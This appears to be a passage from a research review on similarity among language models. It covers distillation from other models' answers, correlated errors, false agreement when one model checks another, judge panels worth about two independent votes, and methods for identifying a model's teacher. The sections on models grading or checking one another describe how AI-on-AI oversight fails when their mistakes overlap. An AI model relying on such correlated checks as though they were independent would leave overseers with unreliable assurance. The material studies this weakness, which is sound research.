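Distillation could produce both patterns. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a student on an American model's answers and then trains it further to follow the government's line on a few subjects. The student would keep its teacher's views on most other topics. A Swiss questionnaire has almost no questions on the few subjects where they differ, so the two models would look the same. On Alali and colleagues' list, five of 24 issues concern China. If the student gave the opposite answer on those five and its teacher's answer on the rest, the two would agree on 79%. DeepSeek and GPT-5 actually agreed on 75%.

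This is only a hypothesis, since shared web text and similar post-training could also make models alike without a teacher, and a Chinese lab could add its government's line to such a model. In the controlled experiments on survey opinions, students picked up less than a tenth of the difference between their teachers, which gives the hypothesis limited support.

The dashboard's public files record each model's choice for every pair of countries, so they could be used to check whether the pattern is real. If it is, DeepSeek's differences from GPT-5.5 should be concentrated in pairs that involve China or its close partners. That result would not show what caused the pattern. A better test would use questions on which the possible teachers disagree, such as those where GPT-5.5 leans left and Claude stays neutral. A student trained mostly on Claude should answer these like Claude, whereas shared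 web text gives no reason to expect it to match one American model more than another.

The most convincing evidence would come from training copies of one base model on different teachers' answers, and another copy on human answers, then giving them all the same training on the Chinese government's line. If the hypothesis is right, the copies should agree about Tibet but differ on taxes and immigration according to their teachers. Researchers could also ask the copies about China indirectly, for example by describing a policy without naming the country. If training on the government's line only masks inherited opinions, a student's answers to these questions should move back toward its teacher's.

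## Whether models make the same mistakes

On questions with a known answer, models from different developers tend to miss many of the same questions and often give the same wrong answer. A second company's model therefore catches fewer of the first one's mistakes than it would if their errors were independent, and a panel of nine models may be worth only about two independent opinions. Part of this overlap comes from faulty answer keys and questions that are hard for every model, and researchers have only partly separated these causes.

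### Error correlation and false agreement

One model can check another by judging the same claims, but the check fails when both accept the same false claim, because the user sees no disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this false agreement. Its frequency depends on how often each model accepts false claims and how much their mistakes overlap.

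To derive the rate, consider only the false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. By the definition of covariance,

FA = p₁p₂ + Cov(E₁, E₂).

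The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated models would have by luck, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated mistakes.

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim in 1% of cases, and the second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.26, both accept 3.3% of false claims and the second model catches 67% of the first one's mistakes. At ρ = 0.36, those figures are 4.2% and 58%. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, both accept the same 10% of false claims and the second model catches none of the first one's mistakes.

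### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. This measure differs from ρ, which reflects whether models miss the same questions, whatever they answer instead.

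When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance would predict.

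Kim and colleagues then used regressions to find which pairs of models agreed most. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the agreement rate, with the other measured features held constant. The last row compares a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average with a pair of average accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
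|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models from the same developer share more wrong answers, but the effect is modest compared with the average agreement of 42 or 60%. On HELM, accuracy predicted agreement much better than a shared developer did. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their differences from human ratings were also strongly correlated, and more so for more accurate models.

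A few pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement this close suggests they share an origin, though error data alone can't show what that origin is.

Smaller studies have found the same tendency in newer models and other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT models with three Claude models on graduate-level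 science questions. The GPT models shared confident wrong answers with the two smaller Claude models more often than chance would predict.

### Adjusting for accuracy

Raw agreement rates make accurate models look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier measure, error consistency, that corrects for this:

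k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance, while two that are each 50% accurate would match on 50%. An observed match of 82% therefore gives k = 0 for the 90% accurate pair and k = 0.64 for the 50% accurate pair.

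Goel and colleagues changed error consistency in two ways. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as agreement. They also used the models' probabilities instead of only their top choices. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another gives the reverse, their top choices differ although the models are almost the same. The new measure, CAPA, is the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities would match, corrected for accuracy as in error consistency. It is 0 for independent models and rises as their mistakes become more similar.

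Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to more than 100 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They compared models of similar capability from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result on accuracy. If the trend continues, the best models will be the least useful for catching one another's errors.

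Shared mistakes also distort how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% against 41%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

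### Pairing models from different families

An obvious remedy is to check a model with one from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on true and false claims from five datasets, using 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They took each model's verdict from its written answer and also from a probe, a simple classifier trained to label claims true or false from the model's internal activations. They compared families using the probes.

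One kind of probe separates true from false claims by the difference between their average activations. With this probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8% within families. With a probe based on logistic regression, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

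Accuracy explains part of this. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families. The table splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula for the first kind of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
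|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Overlap expected by luck, p₁p₂ | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra overlap from correlated errors | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

About half of false agreement comes from the models' error rates alone. Choosing a model from a different family doesn't reduce that half, and it reduces the other half by only about a percentage point. With logistic probes there was no reduction, and when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the reduction with the first kind of probe was no longer statistically significant. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a second model's overlap with the first is better than relying on it having a different developer.

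Better accuracy reduced false agreement. Once the researchers matched how often each method called a claim true, false agreement was 13.3% for the written answers and 9.1% for the first kind of probe. The probes' errors were no less correlated than those of the written answers, so nearly all the improvement came from making fewer mistakes. The second probe still caught only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

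### When every model fails

Pairwise correlations leave out something important for anyone who relies on many models, which is how often all of them fail at once. Two sets of three models can have exactly the same pairwise correlations but very different rates of joint failure. Take models A, B and C and four questions:

- In the first set, A and B miss question 1, A and C miss question 2, B and C miss question 3, and nobody misses question 4.
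- In the second set, all three miss question 1, and then A alone misses question 2, B alone question 3, and C alone question 4.

Two sets of three models can have the same pairwise error correlations but different rates of joint failure. In a test of four questions, suppose every model misses two and every pair in a set misses exactly one in common, so all the correlations are zero. The three models in the first set may never all miss the same question, while those in the second all miss one of the four. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, the rate of joint failure cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations. That rate limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of its models' answers, including a majority vote, because there is no right answer to pick when every model is wrong.

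Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, the same competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. To see how many shared failures the correlations between pairs of models would predict, Chen fitted a standard statistical model in which each AI model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score is too low. The hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlations fitted to the pairs. This statistical model predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of problems when it used one average correlation, and on 2.3% when it used a separate correlation for every pair.

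A simple "common shock" model shows how this could happen. Suppose all the models fail together on a share π of questions, and on the rest each fails independently with probability *a*. With *m* models, the rate of joint failure is

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

If all models fail on the same 5% of questions (π) and each fails independently on 20% of the rest (*a*), two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.17. With ten models, the independent failures almost never all coincide, but all ten still fail on the shared 5%, and adding more models doesn't reduce that share. Chen's data are consistent with this, since actual joint failure matched the prediction with two models but rose above it as models were added, reaching about 2.5 times the predicted rate with 67.

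Joint failure also depends on the format of the question. The mathematics tests used 67 models, the programming test used 18, and the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, a science test, used 52.

| Test | Answer format | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | Open | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | Working code | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
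| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA Diamond | Open | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

When a question has four options, a large pool of models will usually include at least one that guesses correctly. When Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions but kept the science the same, there were some questions that no model answered correctly. Much of the evidence about shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, which may therefore hide the cases where every model fails. The counts are small, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the MATH-500 figure runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

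### How many votes a panel is worth

Developers often have a panel of models vote on whether an answer is good. To measure how much a panel adds, one can ask how many independent voters would be equally informative. Suppose *n* voters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ², because it contains *n* variances and n(n−1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. An average of *m* independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

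m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labeled, the models judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

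The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different families again helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, but the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

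The same formula gives even lower numbers for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know offhand. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 such questions. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 is off by one. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and averaging them cut the typical error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and free of bias on each question, the error would have fallen by 74 to 79%. With a correlation of 0.59 between answers from different models, thirty models would be worth about 1.65 independent estimates.

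Mixing models still helped a little. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. In one of Chen's tests, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. Diversity seems useful mainly when it doesn't bring in weaker models.

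Forecasting appears to give the most extreme result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the formula, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

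But this correlation is hard to interpret. Spiro defined each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions write down unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. Spiro compares the models' figure with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, which may not use the same kind of question or measure of error. It is more telling that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

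### Flawed and hard questions

Models might appear to make the same mistakes because the tests are flawed. When the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Even a few such questions can greatly increase the measured correlation between models' errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two models both give the true answer to those, and each independently errs on 10% of the rest. Their measured error correlation will be 0.21 instead of zero. If they err on only 2% of the rest, it will be 0.60.

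As models become more accurate, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in existing tests, including those in MMLU-Pro's answer key, reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their questions. Goel and colleagues used MMLU-Pro in their experiment with judges.

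Grading can cause the same problem. In Chen's study, the best single model scored only 83.6% on the MATH-500 problems, which is surprisingly low for a frontier model in mid-2026. Chen graded by matching the final answer automatically, and had already replaced an earlier grader that marked some correct answers wrong. If the new grader still rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, at least one model may have solved some of the 17 problems counted as failed by every model.

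Faulty questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of questions as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors even on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes. The correlation was 0.28 for written answers and 0.36 for probes, higher than the 0.24 and 0.19 on TruthfulQA, their noisiest dataset. If faulty labels were the main cause, the noisier dataset should have had the higher correlations.

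Difficulty is harder to rule out. If some questions are hard for every model, models will tend to miss the same ones even if they have nothing else in common. Kohli tested this by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates in each group would have reached about 94% accuracy, but the actual panel reached 72%. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. But a question can be easy for people and hard for language models, so human disagreement may miss much of what makes questions difficult for models.

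Difficulty also doesn't explain why models err in the same direction. A hard Fermi question should produce larger errors, but some models could guess too high while others guess too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models tended to err in the same direction on a given question. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After they removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

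Difficulty alone doesn't make two models choose the same wrong answer. But test writers often include tempting wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Random guessing is therefore a weak baseline, and their data include no human responses to show how often people choose the same wrong answers.

Some multiple-choice results also reflect habits that have little to do with knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would predict. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options and gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in every position, the remaining pattern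 was barely significant and seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

Human answers to the same questions would help show whether models share mistakes because the questions are hard or because of a similarity specific to AI. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favors people because their most common answer was treated as correct, so they could never all be wrong together. A fairer test would use questions whose answers experts had established separately.

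Two models can make the same mistake because the question is hard or because they learned from the same teacher. Either way, the harm is the same for someone who uses one model to check the other, but the cause matters for deciding whether distillation is responsible. These studies grouped models by developer, architecture and accuracy, and none compared models that had learned from the same teacher with models that had not.

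## How much of the likeness distillation explains

Distillation is one of at least four reasons why models from different developers might resemble each other, and nobody has measured how much of the resemblance it explains. Experiments on open models suggest that many shared preferences already exist after pretraining, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes them dominant. But other models write some of the SFT examples, so part of SFT's effect may be distillation.

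### Four causes and what each predicts

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Base models already share preferences and mistakes, and more overlap in their text makes them more alike |
| Similar post-training methods | Models become more alike during post-training, even if people write all the examples |
| Convergence on correct answers | Better models are more alike, but only on questions with a right answer |
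| Distillation | Students pick up their own teacher's arbitrary habits, and students of one teacher agree more than students of different teachers |

These causes can overlap. A base model trained on web pages written by chatbots shares training text with other models and also undergoes a weak form of distillation.

Convergence on correct answers can't explain why so many models name the oak when asked for a tree. The evidence for overlapping pretraining text is much stronger. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded each model's top 20 predictions for the next token just before its final layers. They scored each pair of models by the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over the statements.

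Three Pythia models of different sizes, which share their training text but no weights, scored 0.48 with one another, or about 13 of 20 tokens in common. Fine-tuned models scored 0.39 with their base models, and pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.22, or about 7 tokens. Correcting for shared vocabulary lowered the scores to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.17. Training on the same text therefore made models about as alike as sharing weights did, although the Pythia and fine-tuning scores rest on only three pairs each. Models that other organizations had trained on the same text, with different tokenizers and architectures, were also far more alike than unrelated models.

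The likeness between two of the Pythia models appeared within the first 1% of training. At that point, the correct answer was among the 20 likeliest tokens for only 2% of the factual statements, so the models can't have become alike by converging on the truth.

Shared training text could also produce shared mistakes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, and in about four fifths of those cases they credited a script with a feature it lacks. The models also tended to go wrong on the same kinds of question. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.85 to 0.98, though each was calculated from only ten kinds of question. Fukui attributes the pattern to the training text the models shared.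 Distillation could explain it for DeepSeek, which allegedly learned from both Claude and GPT, but it is a less natural explanation for the similarity among the American models.

### What fine-tuning adds

A few developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, which lets researchers see when its answers become less varied. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied these copies for two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They collected 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. This comparison shows when a model's answers become similar to each other, which isn't necessarily when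 they start to resemble other models' answers.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model to find out whether SFT creates the favorite answers or only brings them out. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y", none of them about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Learning the format was enough to give the model a favorite image for four of the five topics.

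They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained again:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favorite image, that image made up 48 to 92% of its new metaphors.
- When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1 to 12%.
- When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it. Its most common image for time was still a river, at 48%.

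The researchers also repeated the implausible metaphor about time, and the model began to use it after five to seven copies.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a habit but not introduce one. Their repetition test limits that conclusion, since seven copies are less than 1% of a training set of about 1,000 examples. A lab that trains on thousands of answers from one teacher could easily repeat the teacher's most common ideas more often than that. The experiment is good evidence that a stray example won't create a new habit, but weaker evidence that sustained distillation can't. Claude also wrote the added metaphors, including the 30 used to teach the format, so even this experiment involved a little distillation.

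The researchers also tested base models without any fine-tuning. When a prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", the Llama, OLMo and Qwen base models all described doubt most often as a shadow and language most often as a bridge. They differed on nostalgia, and they described time most often as a river (Llama) or a thief (OLMo and Qwen). Some of the likeness between developers' models therefore exists before post-training. It could still come partly from other models, because recent web text contains chatbot answers. Qwen needed the least prompting to produce the same metaphors consistently, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may reflect more assistant-style text in its pretraining data.

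Parikh's one-word census measures likeness to other models directly. Parikh gave its 96 prompts to three series of open models at each stage of training and scored their answers against those of the 105 models in the census. The table shows the average surprisal in bits, where lower means more conventional, and the share of answers that matched the most popular answer.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
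|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

SFT was the largest step toward the other models' answers in all three series. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the drop of 3.44 bits means its typical answer became about 11 times as likely to come from the other models. Part of this drop comes from the model learning to answer questions.

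Parikh therefore ran a second test that doesn't require the model to answer. For each category, Parikh compared the probabilities the model assigned to about six of the census's most popular answers. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the most popular answer's share of the probability from 44 to 58%.

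### Who wrote the fine-tuning data

Distillation could still explain part of these results, because SFT on another model's answers is sequence distillation. OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models in both studies, learned partly from GPT-4o's responses, according to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The large step at SFT could therefore come partly from learning to answer like an assistant and partly from imitating GPT.

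Parikh traced "serendipity", the most common answer in the census, through OLMo's data. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers. After SFT, it gave that word 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those examples include a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often, 21 times.

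This fits the idea that a model-written example passed on the habit, but it is only a correlation. The smaller OLMo and Tülu models never gave the word in 50 tries at any stage, and later training reduced its share in the larger OLMo to 2%. Parikh proposes testing the idea directly by fine-tuning an open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the word. Neither Parikh nor Fortier and colleagues compared SFT on model-written answers with SFT on human-written ones.

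### Relatives that agree and relatives that don't

If lineage matters, related models should share unusual answers as well as popular ones. They did in the census, even after Parikh adjusted for each model's overall tendency to give unpopular answers. But related models usually also share pretraining data and post-training methods, and sometimes weights, so the result can't show how much distillation within a company contributes to the likeness.

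Two DeepSeek models show how much later training can change the answers of models built from the same base. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in the census, while V3.2 scored 3.23, the third most unusual of the 105 models. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. About two thirds of the gap in bits disappeared when Parikh set both models to give their most likely answer, so V3.2 differs mostly in how widely it samples.

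A shared base and a history of distillation did not make DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 equally conformist. V3-0324 gives more conventional answers. DeepSeek made it partly by distilling R1, its reasoning model, but V3.2 also has model-written reasoning in its ancestry.

### Guessing a model's teacher from its behavior

Most developers don't publish which models they learned from, so researchers have tried to work it out from the models' answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how heavily a model had been distilled. In one test, a judge model scored each model's similarity to GPT-4o from 1 to 5, and the researchers took higher scores as a sign of more distillation. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama-3.1-70B.

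The paper's own results show that a high similarity score isn't enough to establish distillation. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, the same as OpenAI's own o1-mini. The models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 were less similar to R1 than R1 was to o1-preview, scoring no more than 3.78. One possible reason for R1's high score is that strong reasoning models solve the same problems in similar ways.

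Lee and colleagues also used adversarial prompts to get models to say who had made them. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another company's model in 25% of attempts, but the figure fell to 7% when the researchers excluded prompts that mentioned such names. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as designed for distillation from GPT, mostly named Microsoft as its maker or co-maker. The Llama-3.1-70B base model misidentified itself 29% of the time, compared with 8% for the version trained as an assistant. These results suggest that the test partly measures whether a developer has trained its model to identify itself. Chatbot text on the web could also lead a base model to call itself GPT without any deliberate distillation.

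Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method that geneticists use to measure how closely populations are related. They had each model continue 128 unfinished texts 32 times and recorded the first few characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of each continuation for two models, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² · ΣP₂²),

with the sums taken over all texts and continuations. The score is 1 if the frequencies are identical and 0 if the models never give the same continuation. For a single text with two continuations, a model that splits 80 to 20 and one that splits 20 to 80 would score 0.47.

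Yax and colleagues used these scores to build family trees of 111 open and 45 closed models, and most models appeared near their known relatives. But OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from different developers, were also close, probably because all three learned from versions of the same web archive. The scores also predicted how well models did on standard benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.68. Two models can therefore be close because they share ancestors or training text, or because they have similar ability.

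Wu and colleagues tested several Qwen models and a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from a public teacher, R1. In all five cases, the model the student started from was among its two closest matches out of 33 candidates. Sharing a teacher had much less effect on similarity. The Llama student's similarity to its closest Qwen-based sibling was 0.24, barely above the average of 0.22 for unrelated models. This test may understate R1's influence, because completing short factual statements requires little of the reasoning a student might learn from R1.

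A separate test compared models' first words with those of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. The Llama student agreed with V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the Llama model it started from. Distillation seems to have caused that ten-point rise. But Qwen3-14B, which isn't one of R1's distilled students, agreed on 86%, so someone judging by the final scores alone would have picked it as the likelier student.

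The most successful method identifies a model's teacher from the grammar of its answers, regardless of their content. Jang and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, counted sequences of three to five, and compared a student's patterns with those of several possible teachers. They adjusted for how close each candidate was to the others, so that a teacher with a generic style wouldn't match every student. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all 12 public models descended from R1's students, although ten of the 12 had gone through further training without new R1 text. A negative result doesn't rule out distillation, however, because further fine-tuning can erase the teacher's patterns.

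Distillation passes on habits of wording and style, and these can survive later training. Yet commercial models are more alike in content than in wording and style. If a common teacher were the main cause, their wording and style would probably be more alike too. This is only weak evidence against distillation, since labs may use different teachers and then each train their models toward their own style.

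### Why similarity can't be both proof and effect

Lee and colleagues use the same similarity score to measure both distillation and homogenization. Suppose a researcher compares 100 pairs of models, labels the 20 most similar pairs as distilled, and then reports that distilled pairs are more similar than the rest. The researcher would find this even if no model had been distilled, because the pairs were chosen for their similarity.

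To measure how much of the likeness between models comes from distillation, researchers need evidence, independent of that likeness, of which models were trained on which others' answers. Developers' documentation is the best source. Providers' account records may show that a lab collected a model's answers, though not that it trained on them. A teacher model's developer could also plant a fingerprint in its answers for student models to inherit.

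Failing that, researchers could infer lineage from one kind of behavior and measure the effect in another. For instance, they might identify likely teachers from grammar, then test whether models with the same teacher give the same political opinions. This removes the circularity but not every confounder, because two models that read the same web text might share both grammar and opinions even if neither learned from the other.

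### An experiment that would settle it

A controlled experiment could avoid the problem. Researchers would take four base models from different developers and fine-tune three copies of each, one for each of three unmodified teacher models, such as versions of GPT, Claude and Qwen. Each copy would train on its teacher's answers. They would fine-tune a fourth copy of each base model on human-written answers, making 16 students in total. Each student would get its own set of prompts from the same pool, so two students could not agree merely because they had memorized the same text.

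The researchers would then compare the students with one another on questions that have many acceptable answers, on political opinions, and on mistakes adjusted for accuracy. Three averages, all taken over pairs of students with different base models, would separate the causes. Here they are with invented figures for one-word answers:

| Pairs of students | Pairs | Agreement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
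| Both learned from people | 6 | 30% |
| Learned from different AI teachers | 36 | 45% |
| Learned from the same AI teacher | 18 | 60% |

In this example, sharing a teacher adds 15 percentage points. Learning from AI instead of people adds another 15 even when the teachers differ, possibly because the teachers are already alike. The remaining 30% would reflect pretraining, the training method and whatever agreement exists among people. If all three figures were near 45%, distillation would explain almost none of the likeness.

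At least one base model should have been pretrained on text from before chatbots became common. Otherwise, the students trained on human data could still have other models' habits from pretraining. The researchers should also train the students further in different ways, as competing developers would, and then repeat the measurements.

Existing work covers parts of this design. In controlled tests, Jang and colleagues trained 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, using four starting models and three unaltered teachers. They correctly identified the teachers of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. Students of the same teacher showed its grammatical habits whichever model they started from. But the tests measured how close each student was to its possible teachers, not how often students agreed with each other, and they included only AI teachers.

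*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) compares students with each other. Twenty students of one language model gave almost the same range of answers, but they also had identical training answers and starting weights, so the result is weak evidence about competing labs. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) swaps teachers under controlled conditions, though with models that classify network traffic. Students resembled their own teacher slightly more than the other, even when the two teachers differed only in their random seed, but not when the students copied only the teacher's labels.

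*Imprinting* also included two unaltered teachers and three students from different developers. The students' avoidance of harm followed their teacher's. This result covers only one disposition, and again there was no human control.

The human control may be the easiest part to add, because Jang and colleagues took their conversation prompts from Dolly and OpenAssistant, two public collections that also include answers written by people. Researchers could train another set of students on those answers and then count how often all the students agree.

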